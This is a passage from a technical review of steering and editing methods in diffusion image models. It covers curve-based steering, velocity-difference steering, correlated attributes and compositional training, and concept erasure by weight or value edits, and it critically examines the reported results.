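These results are evidence against representing each concept with a single direction, but not against representing it with a subspace. The subspace for a concept with five values can have up to four dimensions, which is enough to contain any five points even if the path between them is curved, so concept algebra doesn't need the values to lie on a line.

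### Steering along a curve

Butt and colleagues propose a method called KANSteer, which replaces the line with a curve. It learns a function $e$ that assigns each activation a position on the curve, which is a single number, and a function $\gamma$ that turns a position back into a point in activation space. To steer an activation $x$ by an amount $\alpha$, it adds

$$\nu_\alpha(x) = \gamma\big(e(x) + \alpha\big) - \gamma\big(e(x)\big)$$

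In the hair example, the curve $\gamma(z) = (z,\ z(2-z))$ passes through straight hair at $z = 0$, wavy hair at 1 and curly hair at 2. Moving one unit from straight hair adds (1, 1), and moving one more unit adds (1, -1). If the curve is straight, so that $\gamma(z) = c + zw$, the formula gives

$$\nu_\alpha(x) = \big(c + (e(x) + \alpha)\,w\big) - \big(c + e(x)\,w\big) = \alpha w$$

This is ordinary steering with a fixed vector.

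For every pair of levels from the same starting noise, training adjusts both functions so that the step along the curve matches the difference between the two activations. A penalty keeps the positions in the right order. Both functions are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which build their output from learned functions of one variable. Here each of the 3,072 coordinates of $\gamma$ is a separate smooth function of $z$.

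Butt and colleagues fitted the curve to activations from FLUX.1-schnell, a version that can make an image in one step. They then used it without refitting in FLUX.1-dev, which took 50 steps. They fitted the straight baseline using the same five levels.

| Measure | Schnell, line | Schnell, curve | Dev, line | Dev, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional CLIP (higher is better) | 0.108 | 0.170 | 0.053 | 0.110 |
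| FID (lower is better) | 47.9 | 28.6 | 46.7 | 33.8 |
| LPIPS from the unsteered image | 0.243 | 0.228 | 0.212 | 0.177 |
| Unexplained share of the change in activations | 0.619 | 0.467 | 0.544 | 0.481 |

Directional CLIP, which Kwon and colleagues used to find smile vectors, is the cosine between the change in CLIP's image vector and the change in its text vector. FID compares the steered images with images the model generated directly from the five prompts. The curve was better on every measure, but its directional CLIP was still low, and it left nearly half of the change in activations unexplained. LPIPS counts the intended change as well as any side effects, so it is a poor measure of whether an edit changed only the intended concept.

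### Is the curve the reason for the gain?

Averaged over the separate results for ten concepts on one-step schnell, the curve's lead over the line in directional CLIP is about 0.05 at the three intermediate levels and 0.09 at the last. If the curve helped because it passes through the intermediate levels, its lead should be largest there. A line can reach an endpoint as well as a curve can, so part of the lead must come from something else. The baseline may have been a poorly chosen line, because a line fitted to all five levels doesn't necessarily end at the last one.

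The results for age support the same conclusion. Butt and colleagues describe age as a concept whose levels lie close to a line, yet it showed the clearest improvement on FLUX.1-dev. For the middle-aged level, directional CLIP rose from 0.137 to 0.241 and LPIPS fell from 0.493 to 0.142.

KANSteer may do better because it calculates the position $e(x)$ separately for each patch, so a patch of hair and a patch of wall can get different vectors. The baseline adds the same vector to both. CASteer also adapts to each patch, but along a straight direction. Comparing KANSteer with a baseline like CASteer would show how much of the gain comes from the curve and how much from adapting to each patch.

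Butt and colleagues also fitted both methods to only the first three levels, from straight to wavy hair, then steered towards the last two. The curve did better again, producing curly and coily hair. Beyond the range it was fitted to, however, the curve is exactly a straight line, because each coordinate of $\gamma$ becomes a constant times the same function of $z$. The better extrapolation must therefore come from the line's direction or starting point.

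Within the range, the fitted curves bend only moderately. A straight line captured 75 percent of the variation along the hair curve, the most bent, and 86 percent along the facial expression curve. Yet the straight baseline for hair pointed almost at right angles to the actual steps between levels, which is surprising given how much of the variation a line captured. Its average cosine with those steps was 0.20, compared with 0.88 for the curve.

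It is also unclear how far the findings extend beyond block 18. The measurements cover only what this block adds to the activation. The full activation also contains the updates from earlier blocks, and its path could be straighter or more bent. For steering, Butt and colleagues fitted the vector at only one block but added it at block 18 and all 38 blocks after it, rescaled to each block's typical size.

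### Why small steps can look straight

Earlier work found that diffusion models are nearly linear over short distances. The main tool is the Jacobian, a matrix that contains the rate at which each output of a function changes with each input. For a small step of size $\lambda$ in the direction $v$,

$$f(x + \lambda v) \approx f(x) + \lambda J v$$

A linear approximation holds for any smooth function if the step is small enough, so the useful question is how large the step can be before it fails.

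Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, examined the function that takes a noisy image to the model's estimate of the clean one. A singular value decomposition of its Jacobian gives perpendicular input directions $v_i$, each with an output direction $u_i$ and a gain $\sigma_i$:

$$f(x + \lambda v_i) \approx f(x) + \lambda \sigma_i u_i$$

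At intermediate noise levels, changing the noisy image noticeably changed the estimate in fewer than a tenth of the directions. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) likewise reports that the Jacobian often has low rank at certain steps. It identifies the subspace only near one noisy image.

Chen and colleagues use this in their editing method, LOCO Edit. As in Haas and colleagues' search with a mask, the user marks a region and the method finds the direction that changes it most. LOCO Edit then removes the part of that direction that would change the rest of the image, adds what is left to the noisy image once, and runs the remaining sampling steps. This largely confines the edit to the marked region, but it does not separate different concepts within that region.

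They report that the linear approximation was still accurate at a step size of 40, which is large given that pure noise has a length of about 55 for the 32 by 32 colour images in one of their datasets. But their test was lenient, because it compared the whole predicted image with the whole actual one. Suppose the unedited estimate has a length of 50, and the predicted and actual changes each have a length of 5 but are perpendicular to each other and to the estimate. The two images then have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though the predicted change is completely wrong. Comparing only the changes would have been a better test.

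An edit can also be linear in this sense without passing through wavy hair on the way from straight to curly. The formula adds a growing multiple of one fixed picture, $u_i$, to the estimated image. That works well for hair colour. For curls, the halfway point would be a faint overlay of curly strands on straight ones, and the remaining denoising steps might turn it into waves, or into fully straight or fully curly hair.

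Over longer distances, the space of noisy images appears to be curved. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) used the Jacobian of the map from the noisy image to h-space, the U-Net's bottleneck activations. At each point along a path between two faces, the study found the h-space directions to which the network was most sensitive, then added up how far these directions turned along the path. Across 50 pairs of faces, this total averaged 10.29 along a straight line, 7.69 along an arc of a sphere, and 5.98 along a path that corrected its direction after every small step. The last path approximates a geodesic, the shortest path between two points in a curved space (*The Spacetime of Diffusion Models*, 2025).

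Part of this curvature comes from the geometry of noise rather than from concepts. In a space with many dimensions, two independent samples of noise are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, so the midpoint of the line between them has only about 71 percent of their length. The network was trained on full-length noise at that step, and an arc between the samples keeps that length. The paths also connected whole faces, which differ in many ways at once, so they don't show how the path for any single concept curves.

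Directions are also harder to reuse in a curved space. In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) have to adjust the vector that curls the hair in one image before it can curl the hair in another. They convert the vector to h-space, project it onto the directions available for the second image, and convert it back. This relies on h-space being roughly flat, which they assume based on Kwon and colleagues' results. Park, Kwon and colleagues' first paper found fewer usable directions in Stable Diffusion than in the face models, and a few of these occasionally caused abrupt changes, much like the sudden curls in FLUX.1.

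Edits along straight lines had already failed at times in older image generators. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) attributes these failures to the uneven distribution of real images and lists many methods that follow curved paths instead.

Local linearity and a curved path are compatible. Suppose the levels of a concept lie along an arc of a circle. The residual at the halfway point depends on how much of the circle the arc covers:

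| Arc | Residual at the halfway point, as a ratio of lengths |
|---|---|
| 180° | 0.71 |
| 90° | 0.38 |
| 45° | 0.20 |
| 20° | 0.09 |

A fixed vector could therefore work well for edits between straight and slightly wavy hair but fail between straight and coily hair. Butt and colleagues found the same pattern in their fitted curves, which were closer to a line over short stretches than over the full range. But they measured activations, while Chen and colleagues and Park and colleagues edited noisy images, and none of them studied the same concept in both activations and noisy images.

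### A vector that depends on the current state

Instead of fitting a curve in advance, one can recompute the steering vector as the image forms. Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Fields*, do this for flow models such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. A flow model predicts a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which the noisy image should change. At each step, the method takes the difference between the velocities for a wanted and an unwanted concept:

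$$v^{\Delta}(z,t) = V(z,t \mid c_{\text{wanted}}) - V(z,t \mid c_{\text{unwanted}})$$

Here $z$ is the current noisy latent and $t$ is the time. In tests on FLUX.1, 0.3 times this difference was added to the velocity for the user's prompt. A fixed steering vector is the special case in which the difference is the same everywhere.

This method is closely related to adding and subtracting whole scores. If $t = 0$ is the clean image and $t = 1$ is pure noise, the difference between two velocities in these models equals the difference between the corresponding noise predictions, divided by $1 - t$. The method therefore applies the arithmetic behind negative prompts to a newer kind of model, with a weight chosen to stay close to the original image.

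The main test was removing nudity, with "clothed" as the wanted concept and "nude" as the unwanted one. On 79 prompts designed to produce explicit images, a detector flagged 70.7 percent of the images from unmodified FLUX.1, 37.3 percent with the recomputed vector, and 41.8 percent with the best fixed activation vector that Facchiano and colleagues report. The fixed vector also changed images for harmless prompts more, with an FID from the unmodified model's images of 40.6, compared with 34.2 for the recomputed vector.

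The difference in removal is small, and the fixed vector may remove more at a higher strength. Its best result came at the highest strength in the comparison, and the detection rate was still falling, down from 48.3 percent at the previous setting. Recomputing the vector also takes two or three network evaluations per step, compared with one for the unmodified model. It isn't always necessary, since some of the fixed vectors in the previous section worked across many denoising steps.

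Facchiano and colleagues did not test ordered levels. Their method can blend two prompts in any proportion, so one could blend "straight hair" and "coily hair" at a quarter, a half and three quarters, and compare the results with FLUX.1's images for "wavy hair". Their examples blend things such as a dog and a plate of spaghetti, which have no recognised intermediate state.

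## What happens when two concepts are correlated?

Suppose we edit a portrait of a female nurse to make her male and get a man in a business suit. The sex has changed, but so has the profession. Three different faults can produce this picture:

- The prompts are mismatched. The pair that defined the direction differed in profession as well as sex.
- The model has learned a dependence. Its training images showed few male nurses, so its score for "a man" also pulls towards other professions.
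- The concepts interact. Men and women may dress differently in one profession and alike in another, so no single direction changes sex in both.

A remedy for one of these faults may do nothing for the others.

### Prompts that differ in a second concept

The two-number image from the section on separate parts of the score shows what mismatched prompts do. In that example, raising $z$ moves the score along $(1,-1)$ and raising $w$ moves it along $(0,1)$. Now $z$ stands for sex and $w$ for profession. The calculation below is again not in Wang and colleagues' paper.

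Suppose the two spanning prompts differ by 2 in $z$ but also by 1 in $w$. The difference between their scores is

$$2\,(1,-1) + 1\,(0,1) = (2,-1)$$

and concept algebra takes this as the direction of sex. Now give it a perfect new prompt, which raises $z$ by 2 and leaves $w$ alone. The score should change by $(2,-2)$, but projecting this onto the estimated direction gives

$$\frac{2\cdot 2 + (-2)(-1)}{5}\,(2,-1) = (2.4,\,-1.2) = 2.4\,(1,-1) + 1.2\,(0,1)$$

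The edit raises $z$ by 2.4 instead of 2 and raises $w$ by 1.2, although the new prompt did not touch $w$.

Choosing a different new prompt cannot fix this, because every edit is a multiple of $(2,-1)$ and so changes $w$ by half as much as $z$. In the earlier calculation, a flaw in the new prompt changed only the strength of the edit, but a flaw in the spanning prompts makes the edit change the other concept too.

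Finding the direction of sex from "a businessman" and "a housewife" would be an obvious mistake, because the two prompts also differ in occupation. Wang and colleagues think matched prompts are often not too hard to write, but this may be harder than they suggest. Their style prompts all contained "a portrait of a mathematician", which fixes the subject but not the clothes. The styles included Japanese Ukiyo-e and American West, which could easily change what the mathematician wears as well as how the picture is drawn.

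The prompts "a man" and "a woman" don't mention a profession. But if the model has learned to associate men and women with different jobs, the two prompts still imply different professions. The mismatch then comes from the model rather than their wording.

### A model trained on correlated attributes

Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, measured what a diffusion model learns from correlated attributes. They trained small models on handwritten digits in ten colours, with labels for digit and colour instead of captions. There are 100 possible pairs, and they used three kinds of training set:

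- With uniform coverage, all pairs were equally common.
- With uneven coverage, all pairs occurred, but each digit had favoured colours. Typically, two colours made up about 25 percent of a digit's images each, and the other eight about 6 percent each.
- With partial coverage, digits appeared only in their favoured colours, which left 19 of the 100 pairs.

They then requested a digit in a particular colour in two ways, either by giving the model both labels at once or by adding the separate scores for the digit and the colour using Liu and colleagues' rule. A classifier checked whether the image had both attributes.

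| Coverage | Both labels at once | Scores added | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.98% | 98.15% | 0.16 |
| Uneven | 99.98% | 86.10% | 0.30 |
| Partial, tested on unseen pairs | 33.14% | 7.40% | 2.75 |

The divergence in the last column measures how far the model violates the assumption behind adding scores, which is that the two attributes are independent given the image. For each image $x$, Gaudi and colleagues estimate the probability of every digit and colour from the model itself, by checking which labels let it predict the noise most accurately. They then compare the probabilities of the pairs with the products of the separate probabilities:

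$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(\,p(c_1,c_2 \mid x)\ \big\|\ p(c_1 \mid x)\,p(c_2 \mid x)\,\big)$$

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions agree. Measured in bits, it normally can't exceed 1, so a value of 2.75 must be on a different scale. The numbers are still useful for ranking models, and the ranking matches the success rates.

Gaudi and colleagues trace the failure to what the training objective teaches the model about a single label. For the digit alone, the model learns

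$$p_{\text{train}}(x \mid c_1) = \sum_{c_2} p(x \mid c_1,c_2)\; p_{\text{train}}(c_2 \mid c_1)$$

The last factor is the share of each colour among the training images of that digit. If most 4s were pink, the score for "4" also pulls towards pink, which conflicts with the score for "green" when the two are added. More training on the same images would not help, because this score is correct for those images. Using a separate network for each attribute didn't help either when coverage was uneven, and succeeded 82.6 percent of the time.

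However, this explanation is incomplete for the uneven training set. On clean images, adding the scores works for any pair that occurs, however rarely. The drop to 86 percent must therefore come from the noisy steps or from errors in the learned scores. With partial coverage, the rule has no correct result for the missing pairs, even without noise.

The model also exaggerated the correlation in its training data, producing 4s that varied less in colour than the ones it was trained on. When Gaudi and colleagues prompted the unevenly trained model for a 4 in any colour, the colours had an entropy of 1.71 bits, which is about as varied as three equally common colours. The training 4s had an entropy of about 3 bits, based on the approximate percentages above, which is equivalent to eight equally common colours.

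The same problem appears in photographs. In *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained a model on celebrity faces after removing every blond woman. It produced the requested sex and hair colour only 41 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for a model trained on all combinations. Some of the blond women it generated had beards, because all the blond people in its training set were men and the score for "blond" therefore included male features.

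### Why rare combinations can still succeed

Digits in their unfavoured colours were rare in the uneven training set, but the model almost always drew them correctly when given both labels. For each label pair, the model learns $p(x \mid c_1,c_2)$, the distribution of images with those labels, which doesn't depend on how common the pair is. The model sees fewer examples of a rare pair, but those examples still come from the correct distribution.

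Some models can generate combinations of concepts that were missing from their training data. Gaudi and colleagues also used Shapes3D, a set of computer-rendered scenes labelled with six attributes, and left many combinations out of the training set. An ordinary model given all six labels at once generated the missing combinations correctly 95.9 percent of the time. When the researchers instead added six separate scores, the success rate was 51.6 percent.

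Training images of a nuclear power plant in the Baroque style must be rare too, but rarity alone doesn't prevent an edit from working on the 49 unlikely pairs that Wang and colleagues tested. The prompt "a nuclear power plant" doesn't include Baroque painting, but the spanning prompts can supply the style from other pictures. The edit has a reasonable chance of working if the style looks much the same across subjects.

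### Training the scores to add up

Gaudi and colleagues' remedy, CoInD, adds a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CI}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_1,c_2) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_1) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_2) + \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big\|^2$$

The term is zero when adding the separate scores gives the same result as using both labels. With more than two attributes, training uses a random pair each time, so the extra computation stays constant.

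A toy example in their appendix shows how this can produce a combination that is missing from the data. Four groups of points are centred at the corners $(\pm1,\pm1)$ of a square, and the training set lacks the group at $(1,1)$. Adding the ordinary scores puts samples between $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. If the new term is exactly zero for every pair, the score at the missing corner has to be

$$s_{1,1} = s_{1,-1} + s_{-1,1} - s_{-1,-1}$$

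These three scores belong to Gaussians of equal width, so the result is the score of a Gaussian centred at

$$(1,-1) + (-1,1) - (-1,-1) = (1,1)$$

This is the same arithmetic as king minus man plus woman. With faces, a blond man minus a dark-haired man plus a dark-haired woman gives a blond woman.

The extra term improved composition in most of the tests:

| Test of adding scores | Ordinary training | With the extra term |
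|---|---|---|
| Digits, uneven coverage | 86.1% | 99.95% |
| Digits, unseen pairs | 7.4% | 52.4% |
| Shapes3D, unseen combinations | 51.6% | 91.1% |
| Smiling men, trained from scratch | 10.6% | 8.8% |
| Smiling men, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 14.2% | 49.2% |

The divergence fell as well, from 0.30 to 0.15 for the unevenly trained digits and from 2.75 to 1.17 for the partially trained ones. For the faces without blond women, it fell from 1.68 to 0.36, and the success rate rose from 41 to 85 percent.

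Success rates for individual unseen digit pairs varied widely around the average, from almost zero for some pairs to more than 90 percent for others. In Gaudi and colleagues' results for models trained from scratch on faces, adding the scores for "smiling" and "male" succeeded slightly less often with the extra term, although they claim an improvement. The images did become more realistic, with the FID falling from 95 to 44.

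For the last row of the table, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on celebrity photographs without smiling men. The result shows that the extra term can repair the addition of scores in a large model. It doesn't show that the method can produce something new, because the model had very likely seen many smiling men before the fine-tuning. With both attributes in one prompt, the success rate was about the same without the term (57 percent) as with it (59 percent). The model could already draw smiling men, but adding the separate scores did not make use of that ability.

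Subtraction also improved, but only from 11 to 19 percent. In the model with ordinary fine-tuning, subtracting "photo of a female celebrity" from a smiling face made the face look more feminine.

The classifier that checks these images could be wrong, but the study of blond women also included a test on real photographs. Gaudi and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise blond hair using 20,000 generated faces. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 55.8 percent when the faces came from the ordinary model and 80.7 percent when they came from the retrained one. However, overall accuracy fell from 90.0 to 84.1 percent.

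### Captions that leave out a word

Captions can lead a model to learn a dependence between two concepts even if the training images stay the same. Strawberries are usually red, so people seldom write "red strawberry". *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model PixArt-α drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one.

The researchers reproduced the effect with small images of coloured shapes. They trained a model on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, then asked it to draw a blue triangle. They hid the word "red" in a growing share of the labels for red triangles. With nothing hidden, the model learned to draw blue triangles. As the share grew, its triangles turned purple and finally red. When no label for a red triangle mentions the colour, the model learns to associate the word "triangle" with red as well as with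 the shape.

The model could sometimes draw the right image before ordinary prompts produced it. With half of the colour words hidden, ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 training steps. Asking for a stronger blue than any in the training set, which Park and colleagues call overprompting, worked after about 1,000 steps.

In a separate experiment without hidden words, they tried vector arithmetic. The training set lacked small blue circles. They took the vector $h$ that the network computes from the label, then strengthened its blue component and weakened its large one:

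$$h' = h + \alpha\,h_{\text{blue}} - \beta\,h_{\text{large}}$$

This produced small blue circles in every run from about 6,000 training steps onward. With ordinary labels, some runs produced them only after about 8,000 steps, and others failed to produce them. The comparison gives the arithmetic some advantage, because Park and colleagues tried four values each for $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

To find out why ordinary labels started to work later than vector arithmetic, the researchers took the part of a fully trained model that turns labels into vectors and put it into versions from earlier in training. Ordinary labels then started to work at about the same point in training as the arithmetic. The rest of the network could evidently combine size and colour already, but was not yet receiving the right vector.

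With ordinary labels, a model may never learn to draw a combination of concepts that vector arithmetic can produce. A model trained on celebrity faces that included no women in hats still could not draw them from ordinary labels after 2 million training steps, although vector arithmetic began to produce them after about 500,000.

So vector arithmetic may separate two concepts when a prompt fails to, without any retraining. But Park and colleagues did not try the arithmetic on the models with hidden colour words, so it is unclear whether adding a vector for yellow would make the strawberry yellow.

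### Bucks, does and nurses

Wang and colleagues tested the deer example from the theory, which is the clearest case of interaction, on Stable Diffusion. They computed a sex direction from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass". They then took the score for "a portrait of a nurse" and replaced its part along this direction with the corresponding part of the score for "a man". The edit did not change the nurse's sex.

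The deer direction may have had no effect because the projection removed almost the entire edit. This would happen if the changes that distinguish a buck from a doe are nearly perpendicular to those that distinguish a man from a female nurse. Mismatched prompts are an unlikely cause, since both prompts describe a deer on grass. A learned dependence doesn't explain the result well either, because the direction from "a man" to "a woman" can change a nurse's sex in the same model.

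This is one example, shown in pictures without a success rate. Antlers may not fully explain the result. The spanning prompts describe an outdoor scene, while the picture being edited is a portrait, so the method has to evaluate the deer scores on images that look nothing like deer on grass. The pair "a man on the grass" and "a woman on the grass" would have been a useful control, because if it changed the nurse's sex, we could rule out the scenery as the cause.

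When concepts interact, no single direction can represent "male" for every species, but adding whole scores may still work. The score for "male" is an average over species, weighted by how well the image fits each one, so it should favour antlers once the picture clearly shows a deer. A direction computed from humans stays the same whatever the picture shows. In practice, though, the captions may associate "male" so closely with humans that the model's score for it contains little information about deer.

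### Telling the causes apart

The three faults respond differently to a few simple checks:

| Check | Mismatched prompts | Learned dependence | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one prompt that names both values, such as "a male nurse" | Works | Fails, or works although adding the separate scores fails | Works |
| Find a new direction from "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", and use it on a nurse | Works | Works if the model can draw both | Works |
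| Use that new direction on a builder | Works | Works if the model can draw builders of both sexes | Fails |

If the model can't draw a male nurse when the prompt asks for one, a better direction is unlikely to be enough, though the experiments with hats show that it is worth trying. If the prompt works, the second check removes any difference in profession from the spanning prompts, and the third shows whether the direction also works for another profession.

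Several faults can occur together, so it is best to fix the prompts before concluding that the concepts interact. It also helps to count successes over many random seeds, because one failed image could be due to chance. A direction that transfers half the time suggests a partial interaction.

In the earlier tests on professions, for example, the direction from "a man" to "a woman" worked across many professions with "male person" and "female person" as new prompts. This is evidence against a strong interaction between sex and profession.

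### What each remedy can fix

The simplest remedy for mismatched prompts is to name the second concept and keep it the same within each pair. For example, "a male nurse" and "a female nurse" differ in sex but not in profession, as do "a male builder" and "a female builder". This also helps when the model has learned a dependence between the two concepts, because the prompts now specify the profession.

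Balancing the pairs against each other is less reliable. In the two-number example, suppose one pair differs by 2 in $z$ and 1 in $w$, and another by 2 in $z$ and -1 in $w$. Their score differences are $(2,-1)$ and $(2,-3)$. The average of these is $(2,-2)$, which is exactly the direction of $z$, but concept algebra uses their span, which is the whole plane. If the method keeps both dimensions, the projection removes none of the unwanted differences in the new prompt.

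Another remedy is to remove the second concept's direction from the first, as Haas and colleagues did with glasses and age. This can go wrong even if we know the second direction exactly. Removing $(0,1)$ from the mismatched direction $(2,-1)$ gives

$$(2,-1) - (-1)\,(0,1) = (2,0) = 2\,(1,-1) + 2\,(0,1)$$

The correction has doubled the side effect on $w$, from 1 to 2. The corrected vector is perpendicular to the direction of $w$, but it still changes $w$ because the directions of $z$ and $w$ are not perpendicular to each other. With the inner product based on the inverse covariance, from the section on separate parts of the score, the same correction gives $(2,-2)$, which is right for noise-free images.

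Orthogonalising can also remove part of the target. Suppose we estimate the direction of $w$ from prompts that differ by 2 in $w$ and by 1 in $z$, which gives $(1,1)$. Removing this from $(2,-1)$ leaves

$$(2,-1) - \tfrac12\,(1,1) = (1.5,\,-1.5)$$

This changes $z$ alone, but only because $(1,1)$ happens to be perpendicular to the true direction of $z$. The change is 1.5 instead of 2 because the estimate of $w$ contained some $z$, which the correction also removed. Similarly, pictures of men contain beards, so the "male" direction partly represents beards, and removing it from the "beard" direction may leave a thinner beard. Haas and colleagues' sex vector also became weaker after the correction.

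Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, build matched pairs into training. They found that a single pair such as "very old" and "very young" sometimes gives a direction that also changes other attributes. They therefore combine both prompts with each item $p$ in a list of attributes to preserve, such as the names of races:

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) + \eta \sum_{p}\Big(\epsilon_\theta\big(x_t,(c_+,p)\big) - \epsilon_\theta\big(x_t,(c_-,p)\big)\Big)$$

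Each difference compares an old and a young person of the same race, so race should largely cancel. The formula adds the differences instead of averaging them, so a longer list also makes the edit stronger unless one lowers $\eta$.

One setting of the age slider changed the CLIP score by 3.93 and the image by an LPIPS of 0.06, compared with 3.14 and 0.13 for a method that starts adding scores partway through sampling. The slider therefore made the person look older while changing less of the picture. However, the two methods differ in more than the preservation prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much those prompts contributed.

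The prompts protect only the listed attributes, and not at every strength. *FouRA* (2024), which proposes a different kind of low-rank weight change, trained sliders for age, curly hair and a surprised face. Ordinary low-rank sliders tended to change people's sex and race at high strengths, especially from 4 upwards, even though they were trained on explicit pairs. The effect of a small error in the direction grows with the strength of the edit, so a slider that seems to change only its target at strength 1 may change other attributes at 4.

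Of these remedies, only retraining with the independence term changes what the model has learned about every combination of the attributes. It requires a fixed list of attributes and images labelled with them, and adding a new attribute value means training again. If the term has too much weight, the model ignores its labels and samples from the whole training distribution.

The term also can't handle interactions between concepts. Gaudi and colleagues assume that each attribute produces its own part of the image, which is close to causal separability. If the training set had no bucks, the term would push the model to construct one as a doe plus a man minus a woman. That might give the deer a heavier jaw, but not antlers. When concepts interact, the practical solution is to use a separate direction for each case, such as one for the sex of deer and another for the sex of humans.

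## Can a concept be removed without damaging similar ones?

Removing a concept is the hardest test of subtraction. To stop a model from drawing horses, an edit has to work for every prompt that could produce one while leaving donkeys, zebras and everything else unchanged. Concepts that share the most with the target are most at risk of damage. Erased concepts can also return under prompts that weren't used to test the erasure, so an edit that seems to remove only the target may not have removed it completely.

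### One equation for the weights

Gandikota and colleagues' Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which they also used to balance the sexes across professions, is the usual starting point. It changes the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turn token vectors into keys and values. Write $W$ for either matrix. The columns of $C_1$ are the token vectors of the concepts to erase, those of $C_*$ are their replacements, such as "animal" for "horse", and those of $C_0$ are the concepts to keep. As Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, restate it, the method looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

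$$\|(W+\Delta)C_1 - WC_*\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)C_0 - WC_0\|^2$$

The first term makes "horse" produce the key and value of "animal". The second keeps the outputs for the protected concepts where they were. This is a least-squares problem, so setting the derivative to zero gives the new weights without any training:

$$W' = W\,\big(C_*C_1^\top + C_0C_0^\top\big)\big(C_1C_1^\top + C_0C_0^\top\big)^{-1}$$

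provided that the inverse exists.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose token vectors have two coordinates, with horse at (1, 0) and donkey at (0.8, 0.6). The two are not parallel, so the edit can satisfy both terms exactly: "horse" becomes "animal" and "donkey" stays put. For any other token vector $u$, the output then moves by

$$(n \cdot u)\; W(c_* - c_{\text{horse}}), \qquad n = (1,\ -\tfrac43)$$

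For horse, $n \cdot u$ is 1, and for donkey it is 0. For a pony at (0.96, -0.28), which isn't on the protected list, it is 1.33, so the pony's output moves a third further than the horse's. If the edit had not protected the donkey, the pony's output would have moved only 0.96 times as far as the horse's. Protecting one neighbour can therefore increase the damage to another. Real token vectors have hundreds of coordinates, which leaves more room to avoid this, but the list still doesn't limit the edit's effect in directions it doesn't cover.

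### Three assumptions about related concepts

Three methods from 2026 restrict the edit in different ways, and each makes its own assumption about what similar concepts have in common.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, object that UCE's sum always trades some preservation for some erasure. They turn preservation into a constraint. From the token vectors $C_P$ of many retained concepts they compute the eigenvectors of $C_P C_P^\top$, keep those whose eigenvalues fall below a threshold as the columns of $U$, and allow only edits of the form

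$$W' = W + \Delta P, \qquad P = UU^\top$$

If a retained vector has no component along these directions, $P$ maps it to zero and its output stays the same. In the example, with only the donkey retained, the only permitted direction is (0.6, -0.8), which is parallel to $n$, so the edit is the same as before.

HOSE assumes that the target concept's vector lies partly outside the span of the retained concepts. If the vector for "horse" were a weighted sum of the vectors for "donkey", "zebra" and "mule", no permitted edit could change it. Raising the threshold allows edits in more directions, including some that the retained concepts use a little. Wei and colleagues set a strict threshold in the U-Net's shallow layers, where they find that different concepts share most of their features, and a looser one in the deep layers.

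Sun and colleagues' method, Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE), rotates the weights instead of adding to them. It multiplies them by an orthogonal matrix, so that $W' = PW$ with $P^\top P = I$, and a singular value decomposition gives the best rotation directly. The idea comes from a small experiment with pictures of a cat. Halving the key and value weights hardly changed the cat, rotating a whole layer's weights together changed what the picture showed, and rotating each neuron's weights separately ruined the image. Sun and colleagues conclude that a neuron's direction carries the concept and that the angles between neurons carry the model's general ability.

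To erase many concepts at once, OCE rotates the subspace that they span towards the subspace of the replacements. (The formula printed for this version gives the inverse of the best rotation, probably because of a misplaced transpose.)

A rotation preserves every angle, so if the output for "donkey" stays fixed, the output for "horse" must keep the same angle to it. The horse vector can therefore turn by at most twice that angle, a limit the paper does not discuss. The limit is 74 degrees if the cosine similarity between the two is 0.8, but only 33 degrees if it is 0.96. OCE works best if the replacement is about as similar to the retained concepts as the target was. In practice, the method also lets retained concepts move slightly, which loosens the limit.

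CARE, the method that Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, propose, leaves the weights alone and edits each token's value vector during generation. It builds on AdaVD, which subtracts the part of a value $v$ that lies along the target's value $t$, if the two are similar enough. The trouble is that the value for "Snoopy" also contains whatever makes a picture a cartoon, so subtracting it can damage Mickey Mouse. CARE records the values of about six concepts to keep as the rows of a matrix $B$, and replaces $t$ with

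$$d = \left(\tfrac{1}{M}B^\top B + \lambda I\right)^{-1} t$$

where $M$ is the number of kept concepts. The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that the kept concepts have too, much as the inverse covariance did in Park and colleagues' inner product. A very large $\lambda$ brings back AdaVD.

Suppose the first coordinate of a value stands for cartoon style and the second for Snoopy alone, so that $t = (1, 1)$. If the kept concepts vary only in the first coordinate, with a mean square of 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.2, then $d$ is parallel to (1/6, 1).

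| | Before | After removing $t$ | After removing $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.81, -0.14) |
| Another cartoon character | (1, 0) | (0.5, -0.5) | (0.97, -0.16) |

This assumes that the target concept has a part it shares with other concepts and a part of its own, and that the sample of kept concepts is enough to tell the two parts apart.

### How similar concepts fared

Sun and colleagues erased one object class at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the ten classes of a standard image dataset, and used CLIP to classify the generated pictures. Averaged over five erased classes, the share of pictures classified as the erased class fell from 98.1 percent to 4.6 percent, compared with 14.0 percent for UCE. Accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at 98.7 percent.

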